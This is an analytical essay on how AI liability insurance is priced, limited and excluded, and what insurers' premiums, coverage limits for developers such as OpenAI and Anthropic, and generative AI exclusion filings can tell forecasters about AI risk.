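In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to customers who adopted them. Instead, insurers mostly rely on long questionnaires to assess customers' security. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, but forget to switch it on for old accounts. Insurers may also avoid collecting detailed reports of attacks, because people suing the customer might obtain them and use them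 in court. Because most insurers couldn't tell which customers were well protected, they based prices on revenue and industry.

Crude pricing can be profitable. Suppose two companies of the same size run AI refund agents, and the expected loss is $20,000 for one and $80,000 for the other. An insurer that charges each of them $100,000 collects $200,000 and expects to pay out $100,000, which is enough to stay solvent. A technical assessment that costs $10,000 per customer would use up a fifth of the average load (the premium minus the expected loss), and a competitor that skips it can offer a lower price.

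But an insurer that assesses both companies can win the safer one by charging $90,000. After expected claims and the cost of both assessments, it keeps $50,000. The competitor is left with the riskier company and keeps $20,000. Assessing customers is therefore profitable if it is cheap and reliable and if customers' risks differ a lot. Schwarcz and Wolff think it will be neither cheap nor reliable for AI, since even developers don't agree on how to make these systems secure. They cite a survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which only 20% of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI against cyber risks. They also point out that AI losses are spread over many kinds of policy, which gives insurers fewer chances to build expertise.

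Trout and colleagues accept that insurers handled cyber badly but think AI could go differently. An insurer can test an AI agent much as security firms test a network by trying to break into it, and it could arrange with the model's developer to monitor how customers use it. Market concentration may help, because many products run on a few models, so one thorough evaluation of a model is relevant to many customers. Trout and colleagues cite as precedents Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and a project that pooled malpractice claims and helped to reduce deaths in medicine.

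Trout's own article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a stronger case for the largest developers. It proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), to cover a few of them for catastrophic risks. With invented numbers, if each developer paid $100 million a year, a $5 million examination of each would use only 5% of the insurer's premiums. The same examination of the refund agent's maker would cost 50 times that company's premium.

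Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers decided they needed technical testing, although the company did not fund the article. The disagreement with Schwarcz and Wolff is smaller than it looks. Trout expects the specialised insurer to appear only if governments intervene, and Trout and colleagues think the broader market needs industry-wide coordination that it doesn't yet have. Neither side claims that most of today's premiums reflect careful testing.

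Forecasters should therefore assume that a typical AI premium mostly reflects the customer's size and industry. It rises with the customer's revenue even if its AI is no more dangerous, and two companies can pay the same premium when one's expected losses are four times the other's. The discount an insurer gives customers who pass a particular safety test would be more useful to know, because it would show how well the insurer believes the test predicts claims.

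### Which companies buy cover

The price of AI cover also depends on who wants it. Suppose half of all companies using AI have an expected loss of $20,000, the other half have one of $80,000, and insurers can't tell them apart. Ignoring the load, an insurer that covered every company would break even at $50,000. If the safer companies are willing to pay only $40,000, they go without cover, and the insurer has to charge the riskier half $80,000. Because of this adverse selection, a forecaster who took $80,000 as the average expected loss from using AI would overestimate it by 60%.

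*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls that customers describe are real.

In February 2025, Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions for their businesses, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets, and found signs of adverse selection. More than 90% wanted cover for the risks of generative AI, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more than their current insurance costs to get it. Demand was higher among firms with more exposure to these risks and firms that had already suffered severe AI failures, even after controlling for firm size, industry and country.

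The evidence is suggestive at best. The survey recorded what people wanted, not what they bought or the claims they later made, and a firm that has had a serious AI failure may have become more careful since. One of the two measures of demand was whether a firm believed its existing policies already covered generative AI, which is an odd choice because such a firm has less reason to buy more cover. More than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed this, and those relying on silent AI cover may learn they were wrong when they make a claim.

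Everyone in the sample used generative AI at work and had bought or renewed insurance within three years, so the 90% doesn't apply to businesses in general. Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. Willingness to pay also isn't a market price. A company that spends $500,000 a year on insurance might say it would pay 10% more, or $50,000, when an insurer might want $150,000.

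Insurers that worry about attracting the riskiest customers can lower their coverage limits instead of raising their prices, so a forecaster who watched only prices would miss that response. Jia and colleagues expect this worry to make insurers hesitant to offer high limits for AI risks, as it did in the early years of cyber insurance.

### How much the largest developers can buy

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. According to Dey's account for Reuters, one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was significantly lower, but all of them agreed that it fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses from the lawsuits against it. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at Aon, the broker OpenAI had used, said insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers".

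OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that a business owns in order to insure itself. Captives are common among large companies. Because the company owns its insurer, the premium doesn't reflect any outsider's opinion of the risk, so it is useless to a forecaster. Under Trout's proposed insurance mandate, frontier developers could not use a pure captive to meet the requirement.

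A single case can exceed such limits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action by authors, five times the highest reported figure for OpenAI's cover. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was partly using its own funds for potential settlements. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) cites the company's share prospectus to confirm that insurance did not pay the whole $1.5 billion.

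Anthropic submitted that prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to the American securities regulator on October 26. The company warns that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). After a catastrophe, it adds, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover the harm (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also thinks insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

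These statements describe how large a loss could be but don't indicate how likely it is. Companies that sell shares to the public list everything that might go wrong, partly so that investors can't later sue them for leaving something out. A developer that put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million could honestly publish the same sentence as one that put it at one in ten. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity. The insurance passages neither support nor contradict that estimate.

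Sellers also lists two smaller disclosures. Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Its directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when somebody sues a company's managers, is becoming more expensive. Companies normally pay more for this cover when they go public, because shareholders can then sue over a fall in the share price, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing about AI from the increase.

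Anthropic needs insurance less than a smaller company would. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has about $131 billion on hand. The copyright settlement cost little more than 1% of that amount, and a $300 million policy would barely matter. A developer also has little reason to insure against losses greater than everything it owns, because bankruptcy would leave those losses with its victims. Developers' cover may therefore fall short of the harm they could cause partly because they choose not to buy more. In 2025, though, OpenAI reportedly wanted more cover than it could get.

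### Why the limits are low

A general shortage of capital is the least likely explanation. A limit of $300 million is less than 0.04% of the world's reinsurance capital. Commercial insurance rates had already been falling for about a year when the figure for OpenAI appeared, so insurers had money but too few customers. OpenAI lacked insurers willing to commit capital to this particular risk. Large policies are usually made up of smaller ones, so a $300 million limit might need thirty insurers each risking $10 million.

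A high expected loss normally raises the price of insurance rather than lowering the limit. If OpenAI had a 5% chance each year of losing the full $300 million, an insurer would pay out $15 million a year on average and might charge double that, $30 million. Cover becomes impossible to sell only when the loss is so likely that the premium approaches the limit. At a 50% chance, the same markup would bring the premium to $300 million, and nobody would pay that. Copyright claims were close to this point in 2025, because authors and publishers had already sued several developers. Insurers don't normally cover lawsuits that a customer knows about when it buys the policy, and they would be wary of similar suits likely to follow.

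Legal uncertainty makes even the average cost hard to estimate. Anthropic's settlement ended one case without deciding whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. Jia and colleagues note that American courts are still working out what standard of care applies to software. Legislation has not settled much either. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, makes large AI companies report on risks and safeguards but does not focus on who is liable for harm. This uncertainty can make insurers hold back even if they don't expect large losses.

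Legal uncertainty also makes claims correlated. Developers train their models in similar ways, so one court ruling could make all of them liable, and an insurer covering five developers could have to pay the full limit on every policy. Technical faults have the same effect. An insurer that covers both a developer and the companies using its model might have to pay all of them after one failure. A developer that has promised its customers unlimited indemnities could face their losses as well as its own. Schwarcz and Wolff predicted that insurers would respond by capping cover for AI losses or excluding them, as many cyber insurers did with state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure.

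The observed limits are most consistent with legal uncertainty and correlated claims, and a high expected loss from copyright suits is a further reason for them. Neither main reason requires insurers to think AI is likely to escape human control. The claims they have seen are of other kinds. EconoFact lists copyright suits, suits over suicides and a murder, and a Florida jury's award of more than $240 million after a fatal crash involving Tesla's autopilot. These are serious harms to consumers and copyright owners, and they would make insurers cautious even if nobody worried about a loss of control.

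The low limit also makes it hard to infer from prices what insurers think about extreme risks. Suppose a $300 million policy has a 5% yearly chance of paying out in full over copyright and a 0.1% chance of doing so over a catastrophe. The expected yearly payout is $15 million for copyright and $0.3 million for the catastrophe. If the insurer decided that a catastrophe was ten times as likely, the total would rise from $15.3 million to $18 million. An ordinary change in the load could easily cancel out this increase of less than a fifth.

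Changes in coverage limits may be easier to interpret. If the courts settle the copyright question and developers can soon buy much more cover, the law was probably the main obstacle. If limits stay low after the law is clear and while capital is still plentiful, insurers are more likely to be worried that one failure could cause losses for many customers. Such low limits would be better evidence about large AI accidents than any of the 2025 and 2026 figures.

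## AI exclusions and how far insurers copy one another

An exclusion removes cover altogether, whereas a low limit like the one OpenAI obtained leaves the customer with some. By July 2026 American insurers had made thousands of filings with state regulators so they could exclude generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most of those filings used the same few standard clauses, so they represent far fewer separate judgments than filings.

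### How ordinary policies came to cover AI

Insurers are using the exclusions to end "silent AI", the cover for AI losses that ordinary policies give by not mentioning AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) gives the example of an AI vision system that inspects products on a factory line. A human inspector might miss one bad unit, but a miscalibrated system can pass an entire defective run, leaving the manufacturer with thousands of identical claims. The manufacturer's insurer may have set the premium before the factory bought the system.

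Insurers had the same problem about twenty years ago, when customers began to claim for hacking under ordinary property and liability policies. They added exclusions for this "silent cyber" risk and sold separate cyber policies instead.

Insurers have excluded AI earlier than they excluded cyber. They excluded cyber after losing money on it, but when the AI exclusions began to appear, analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI, quoted by Reinsurance News, could find no insurance claims arising from the output of language models. Customers also have fewer alternatives. Businesses that lost cyber cover could buy a cyber policy, but Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that no state-licensed product yet replaces the general liability cover that the AI exclusions remove.

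### What the new exclusions remove

Most American general liability policies build on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In the standard policy, Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. In July 2025 ISO published six optional forms that exclude generative AI. Three of them are for general liability policies, and insurers could attach those from January 2026.

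W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much broader clause for other kinds of policy and called it "absolute". It applies to directors' and officers' insurance, fiduciary liability insurance (for people who manage benefit plans), and errors and omissions insurance (for professional services that cause customers financial loss). The table follows the wording in PropertyCasualty360 (2025) and in the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

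| Exclusion | Policies it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (harm from goods sold or work finished) | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
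| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Any claim arising out of anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, the customer's statements about AI, or breaches of AI law |

The ISO forms define generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Even a weak link between the AI and the loss can be enough for the exclusion to apply, because the loss only has to arise out of AI. Rosanes describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to an accident, the exclusion could apply to the whole claim.

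Berkley's clause is broader still. It defines AI as any system that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions from its input, which would include credit-scoring software as well as chatbots. The clause also names promises made by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent".

That last item matters a lot to the maker of the refund agent. The agent's most likely mistake is to promise refunds that nobody owes, and the shops would claim for that under an errors and omissions policy, which would pay nothing with Berkley's exclusion attached. The ISO forms would make almost no difference to that claim, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover purely financial losses. They would matter if the agent falsely accused a shopper of fraud and the shopper sued for defamation.

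These clauses apply regardless of the size of the loss. CG 40 47 excludes both a $20,000 defamation claim and a $5 billion accident, so an insurer that attaches it may be worried about either.

### Filed forms and used forms

In most American states, licensed insurers have to file new clauses as well as prices, so the filings show which insurers are preparing to exclude AI. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. The records came from 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 of them were in force.

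The figures overstate the number of decisions, because an insurer that wants to use a clause nationally files it in each state. Eighty-two insurers that each filed one form in all fifty jurisdictions would have produced 4,100 records. The real number of insurers could be higher, since not all insurers operate in every jurisdiction, or lower, since many filed several forms.

Insuraviews, which collects insurers' filings from every state, compiled the most detailed breakdown, covering more than 40,000 forms of all kinds filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. Big “I”, the American association of independent insurance agents, summarises the results in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings, and two of them, Liberty Mutual and AXA, made almost 28%. Insuraviews' analysts took this as a sign of "coordinated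 form development and ISO influence" rather than independent innovation by insurers.

About 40% of the AI filings concerned umbrella and excess policies, which start paying when an ordinary liability policy has reached its limit. That is only slightly more than the share for exclusions of every kind in the same data, about 37% (5,498 of roughly 15,000), and less than the share for human trafficking exclusions, which was more than half. The comparison gives little support to the analysts' view that insurers were protecting their highest layers first, which would suggest that they feared very large AI claims in particular. ISO also filed an update to its umbrella programme in 2025, according to Verisk's *2025 Year in Review*, which would have given insurers a reason to file umbrella forms whatever they thought of AI.

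Filing a form only gives an insurer permission to use it. Big “I” calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an underwriter may attach to a few risky customers' policies or to none. Some insurers file early because the regulator's clock starts on the day of filing. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists AIG among five large insurers that had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April. Yet AIG had told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it "has no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*.

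The article's count also doesn't support its headline about "thousands" of policies. The 2,369 records in force are clauses that insurers may use in particular states, and nobody has published the number of policies that contain them. An insurer with one record in force could attach the clause to 50,000 policies or to none.

George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, expected 95% of insurers to use Verisk's generative AI exclusions immediately, as Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports. Testudo sells AI cover to businesses whose other policies exclude it, so it gains if he is right. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, said in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). Lam also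 thinks exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who can't remove the AI part of a risk may refuse the whole customer. On that view, an insurer that excludes AI may be comfortable with the customer's other risks.

### Insurers that promise AI cover

Some British insurers have instead stated in their policies that AI is covered. In September 2026 Beazley added a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks to its cyber policy (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026). The specialist insurer CFC had added similar wording to its media policy in July (Recamara, *CFC extends affirmative AI cover to media policy, completing wider portfolio rollout*, 2026). It then did the same for intellectual property (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI'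 In Policy Updates* contrasts British insurers with American ones, which remain focused on exclusions.

The same few models are sold in London and New York, so the contrast can't come from a difference in how dangerous AI is. Law and competition are more plausible explanations. American juries can award very large damages, and insurers that expect high awards have more reason to exclude AI. The two groups are also addressing different policies, since the British promises concern cyber attacks, media and intellectual property, while ISO's forms change general liability. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the American law firm Fenwick, finds that cyber policies remain the most stable source of AI cover in the United States too.

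An insurer's explicit promise to cover AI losses may add less cover than it seems to. Cyber policies already paid for hacking, so an insurer takes on little new risk by confirming that it will pay when the hacker used AI. Fenwick warns that some clauses affirming AI cover list particular losses, and so may cover less than a policy that doesn't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers have neither excluded AI losses nor explicitly covered them.

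### Why insurers copy one another

Shared forms make it cheaper for insurers to copy an exclusion than to write one. Suppose an insurer thinks an AI exclusion would save it $10 million if AI claims turned out badly. If drafting its own clause and defending it to fifty regulators costs $300,000, the insurer will bother only if it puts the chance of a bad outcome above 3%. If filing ISO's clause costs $30,000, a chance above 0.3% is enough. Filing the ready-made form therefore reveals very little about an insurer's opinion. Writing its own clause reveals a bit more, even if the drafting is poor, as when Frederick Mutual defined artificial intelligence as "anything that uses artificial intelligence" (The Insurer, 2025).

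Insurers also help write the shared forms. ISO shows its drafts to panels of participating insurers and revises them in response, according to Verisk. A few large members can have a lot of influence. In the late 1980s a group of American states sued four big insurers and several reinsurers, alleging that they had pressed ISO to narrow its standard liability policy, partly by removing pollution cover. In 1993 the Supreme Court allowed the case to continue, and the companies later settled.

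Copying can make sense for each insurer and still destroy information. Suppose twenty insurers are deciding whether to adopt CG 40 47. Each starts out thinking that AI claims are equally likely to be severe or mild, and each has analysts who are right 70% of the time. The first two insurers decide simultaneously. Both teams of analysts expect severe claims, so both insurers adopt the form. The third insurer's analysts expect mild claims, but its managers have seen two adoptions and reason that two teams are more likely to be right than one, so they adopt it too. The fourth insurer learns nothing from the third's decision, because the third would have adopted the form whatever its analysts expected. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so are the other sixteen.

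All twenty insurers now exclude AI, but only the first two decisions provide any information. A forecaster who understands this should put the probability of severe claims at 84%, while one who counted twenty independent opinions would be almost certain. If claims were going to be mild, there would be a 9% chance that the first two teams were both wrong and the whole market excluded AI by mistake.

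Some insurers will copy an AI exclusion without changing their opinion of the risk. Suppose ten insurers each cover ten customers who use AI heavily. If nine of the insurers exclude AI, the heavy users will move to the tenth, which could end up with all 100. Its expected AI claims would then rise tenfold although AI is no more dangerous than before, and it would probably have to exclude AI or charge much more. Reinsurers can force the same result. If they stop covering AI, an insurer must either keep the whole risk or pass the exclusion on to its customers, much as happened with terrorism in 2001.

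When insurers in London share a large risk, a broker approaches a lead underwriter, who studies the risk and sets the price and terms. Other underwriters then sign up for shares, usually on the same terms. A $300 million policy may carry thirty insurers' names but be priced from one analysis. In 2007, in its inquiry into business insurance, the European Commission raised the concern that this practice kept insurers' premiums aligned. Followers do check the lead's work to some extent and can refuse to join, so their signatures are some evidence about the risk, but much weaker evidence than thirty separate quotes.

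Managers can also protect their careers by copying competitors. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1931 that a "sound" banker is one who, when he is ruined, is ruined in the conventional way along with his fellows, so that nobody can blame him. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this in 1990. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, so a manager's mistake looks like bad luck if everybody else made it too, and like incompetence if nobody else did. A head of underwriting who covers AI when competitors exclude it, and loses $50 million, may be fired. If AI turns out to be harmless, the managers who excluded it have only missed some premiums, which few people will notice.

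Customer demand gives insurers a reason not to exclude AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make policies less attractive because almost every business now uses AI. She expects some insurers to cover the risk for an extra premium. Pressure from customers should be strong in a soft market like that of 2026, which is one reason insurers may not use the exclusions they have filed.

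### Evidence of copying

Few researchers have tested directly whether insurers copy each other's exclusions. In the closest study, on cyber insurance, Sasha Romanosky and three colleagues collected more than 100 policies from regulatory filings and listed every kind of loss that each one covered or excluded. They needed only five policies to find every topic of coverage and thirteen to find every topic of exclusion (quoted in Schneier 2017, *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*). Pricing varied much more. Some insurers charged a flat rate, others adjusted it for revenue and industry, and a few also considered customers' security. At least one told its regulator that it had developed its rates by looking at those of its main competitors.

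These results fit the idea that insurers think more independently about prices than about exclusions, but similar policies aren't proof of copying, because insurers may each have reached the same view of the risk. Timing helps separate copying from agreement. Concern about AI has grown for years, yet Trades Coverage counted no exclusions in mid-2025, and insurers began to file them a month after ISO published its forms. Filings peaked at 413 in February 2026. The publication of a form explains that pattern better than a sudden change of opinion about AI. However, Trades Coverage traced the exclusions to ISO's forms, so its count may miss insurers that had already written their own.

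Shared risk models are a separate problem, because they affect insurers' prices and capital as well as their exclusions. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich and Sabuco, 2019) simulates insurers and reinsurers that collect premiums and occasionally pay for very large disasters. The simulated companies use risk models that contain errors, and the researchers varied how many different models were in use. When too few were in use, more companies defaulted, more customers went unpaid, and the industry earned less. Reinsurance reduced these effects but didn't eliminate them.

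The reason is that insurers with different models make different mistakes. If one model underestimates floods, the insurers that use it may fail after a flood while the others survive, but if every insurer uses it, they may all fail together. The simulation was a response to European rules that require insurers to use certified models, which only a few firms supply. It shows what happens when insurers share models, but it doesn't measure how much real insurers depend on shared models. If one company came to dominate AI risk modelling, the AI premiums of twenty insurers would reflect roughly one estimate of the risk.

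### Earlier exclusions

In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, the statistician at the insurer Prudential, wrote in a US government bulletin that life insurers in the United States and Canada generally declined asbestos workers because they assumed the work damaged health. They were right, and governments did not restrict asbestos until decades later. But liability insurers kept covering asbestos manufacturers and did not add exclusions until the mid-1980s. The rating agency AM Best has put the eventual cost of asbestos to American insurers at about $100 billion. A forecaster in 1950 would have found a warning about asbestos in life insurance but not in liability insurance.

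The virus exclusion of 2006 was also a success. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the hotel group Mandarin Oriental collected about $16 million from its insurers for lost business. ISO then drafted an exclusion for losses caused by viruses and bacteria, and mentioned the possibility of a pandemic in its explanation to regulators. When COVID-19 closed businesses in 2020, an NAIC survey found that 83% of policies covering lost income had an exclusion of this kind. The courts mostly sided with insurers. But the exclusion was a response to an earlier epidemic, and it gave no indication of when the next one would come.

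In the late 1990s insurers also excluded losses from the millennium bug, a flaw that could make computers misread the year 2000 as 1900, but few serious failures followed. It is hard to know whether that was a false alarm, because businesses and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, some of which the exclusions may have encouraged.

Many liability policies exclude harm from the electromagnetic fields of power lines and mobile phones, largely because studies linked magnetic fields to childhood leukaemia. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2002 and radio waves in 2011, but more than thirty years of concern have not led to a wave of successful claims.

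In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes had effects like those of asbestos in mice. Later that year Continental Western, an American insurer, excluded nanotubes and nanotechnology from its policies because, it said, nobody could yet quantify the risk. Large claims have not followed so far, though any disease caused by nanotubes could take decades to appear, as asbestos diseases do. Continental Western belongs to W. R. Berkley, which introduced the "absolute" AI exclusion. An insurer that is quick to exclude new things may be the first to spot a real danger, but its exclusions are weaker evidence of danger than those of a more selective insurer.

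These cases don't show how often exclusions turn out to be justified, because they aren't a random sample. Historians write books about asbestos, and lawyers argued over the virus exclusion in thousands of lawsuits, but hardly anybody remembers an exclusion for something that never caused a loss. Suppose insurers excluded 72 new things, 9 of which proved dangerous, and people remember 8 of the dangerous ones and 3 of the others. Then 73% of the remembered exclusions would have been justified, compared with 12.5% of all of them.

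### How far an exclusion should move a forecast

Those 72 exclusions come from a simple example. Take 100 new technologies, of which 10 will cause severe insured losses and 90 will not. Suppose insurers exclude 90% of the dangerous ones and 70% of the harmless ones, which makes 9 and 63. A forecaster who hears that insurers have excluded a new technology, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance that it is dangerous at:

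9 / (9 + 63) = 12.5%

The news has raised the estimate only from 10% to 12.5%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3.

The 70% is a guess, but insurers do exclude risks readily. Verisk tracks more than 60 emerging risks. In the year it filed the AI forms, it also filed exclusions for human trafficking, assault and battery, and space weather (the effects of solar storms). Insuraviews' data included 554 filings to exclude PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Even if insurers excluded just 30% of harmless novelties, the estimate would rise only to 25%.

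The number of insurers matters only to the extent that they decide separately. If twenty insurers decided independently, with the same 90% and 70% probabilities, the forecaster could raise the ratio to the twentieth power, giving about 152, and the estimate would rise from 10% to 94%. If nineteen of them copied the first, the estimate would rise only to 12.5%. For AI, the right estimate is somewhere between the two and, based on the filing data, much closer to 12.5%.

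In this example, the absence of an exclusion is a stronger signal than an exclusion. Insurers don't exclude 1 of the 10 dangerous technologies and 27 of the 90 harmless ones, so the chance that a technology is dangerous falls from 10% to 3.6% if they don't exclude it. The British promises of AI cover would therefore deserve more weight than the American exclusions if they applied to the whole range of AI losses. But a promise to cover AI-assisted hacking is no evidence about accidents, and liability insurers' policies went a long time without mentioning asbestos, which is a reason for caution.

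An exclusion that costs the insurer money is better evidence of danger than one that costs it nothing. Suppose insurers would add an unpopular exclusion to most of their policies, and lose customers over it, for 60% of dangerous technologies but only 15% of harmless ones. If they did this for a technology thought to have a 10% chance of being dangerous, the estimate would rise to 31%. Renewals could provide data on this, since that is when customers find out whether their insurer has added the exclusion and whether a competitor will leave it out.

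The price of removing the exclusion would be even more useful. Insuraviews' analysts expect some insurers to restore cover for customers who disclose their AI use and let the insurer audit it. If an insurer charged a retailer $20,000 for a liability policy with the AI exclusion and $20,200 without it, the $200 would be a rough upper limit on what the insurer expected to pay for that retailer's AI claims, unless it was selling the cover at a loss. If the difference were $8,000, the insurer would be worried about either the claims or how little it knew about them.

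## How insurers have priced disasters without precedent

An insurer selling AI cover has almost no past claims to go on, so part of what it charges is for uncertainty about the probability itself, which economists call ambiguity. Researchers have measured this part by asking professionals to price imaginary risks, varying only how much experts knew about the probability. Evidence also comes from the prices that insurers and investors charged for real risks, namely nuclear power, terrorism and pandemics.

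### Experiments on ambiguity

*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) describes three postal surveys of American insurance professionals. The questionnaires presented different versions of the same risk, including one in which the probability of a loss was well established and another in which the best estimate was the same but experts were very unsure of it and disagreed widely.

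The first survey had responses from 463 actuaries. In one question, they priced a warranty on a computer part that costs $100 to repair, for a manufacturer with 100,000 of the parts. With a 1% chance of failure, the expected loss is $1 per part. The table shows the prices implied by their median answers. Each group had only 14 to 22 actuaries.

| How the parts fail | Price per part, 1% well established | Price per part, 1% ambiguous |
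|---|---|---|
| Independently | $1.05 | $2.00 |
| All together or not at all | $1.22 | $11.11 |

If the parts fail independently, a cautious insurer has a good reason to charge more when experts disagree about the failure rate. About 1,000 parts will fail if the rate is really 1%, but 5,000 will fail if it is really 5%, and selling more warranties doesn't remove that risk. If the parts all fail together, the insurer faces a single 1% chance of losing $10 million, whether or not the experts agree. Yet the actuaries charged nine times as much when the experts disagreed. A forecaster who took their $11.11 price as the expected loss would put the probability at 11% instead of 1%. The case where all the parts fail together is also the one that most resembles AI agents built on one shared model.

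The increases were smaller in the other two surveys. Underwriters from 43 companies priced cover for a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, which has an expected loss of $10,000. For a leaking underground tank of toxic chemicals, their average price was $17,500 when the probability and the loss were both known, $27,000 when only the probability was ambiguous, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too. Across the tank, an earthquake and an unnamed danger, ambiguity about the probability alone raised prices by 19% to 54%. The reinsurers who answered the questionnaire, only 9% of those surveyed, raised theirs by 26% to 69%.

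Some actuaries wrote their reasoning beside their answers. One multiplied a 35% probability by a $100,000 loss, then by 1.25, and labelled the 1.25 "Conf factor". When the probability was well established, the same actuary multiplied by 1.0. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that several people involved in setting a price may each add a margin like this without knowing that the others have. If the actuary, the underwriter and the reinsurer each add 25%, the price almost doubles.

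Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether the kind of ambiguity affects the prices insurers set. They asked 80 American insurers, nearly two thirds of them actuaries, to price a year's cover for 1,000 homes. A flood, hurricane or fire that severely damaged a home would cost $100,000. Two modelling firms supplied the yearly probability of such damage, and their advice came in three versions.

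| Advice from the two firms | Average premium per home | Median premium per home |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 |
| Both say between 0.5% and 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 |

The averages (geometric means) rose by 25% and 30%, which Cabantous and colleagues attribute to ambiguity aversion. Much of that rise can be explained without it. An insurer that trusts both firms equally should use the ordinary average of 0.5% and 2%, which is 1.25%. This raises the expected loss by 25%, from $1,000 to $1,250. The paper checks for this but mistakenly uses $1,125. The medians are harder to explain this way because they rose by 50% and 92.5%.

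The method of averaging expert estimates matters more when the experts are further apart. If one modeller put the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 0.1% and another put it at 10%, an insurer that gave them equal weight would use about 5%, while a forecaster who preferred the geometric mean would use 1%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of about five before the insurer added anything for ambiguity.

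Ambiguity can also lead insurers to refuse coverage. Six of the actuaries said on their questionnaires that they would refuse to insure the risks described, and all six had received versions with ambiguous probabilities. In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one that experts disagreed about, at a higher price, but would tend to refuse at any price if they suspected that somebody was withholding an important fact. Insurers of AI face both problems, since the experts disagree and the developers know more than the insurers do.

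These experiments suggest that insurers would overprice a disaster without precedent. But every questionnaire named the danger and gave its probability, while outside an experiment insurers have to notice the danger first.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, which soon asked liability insurers for limits of $50 million to $100 million. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959), Butler recalls that a $10 million limit was then a major undertaking, and that insurers worldwide could probably have offered no more than $20 million for any one risk. In the spring of 1956 American insurers formed two pools, which shared every nuclear risk among their members. With 246 member companies and reinsurers abroad, the pools could offer $60 million per site. They issued their first policy in March 1957.

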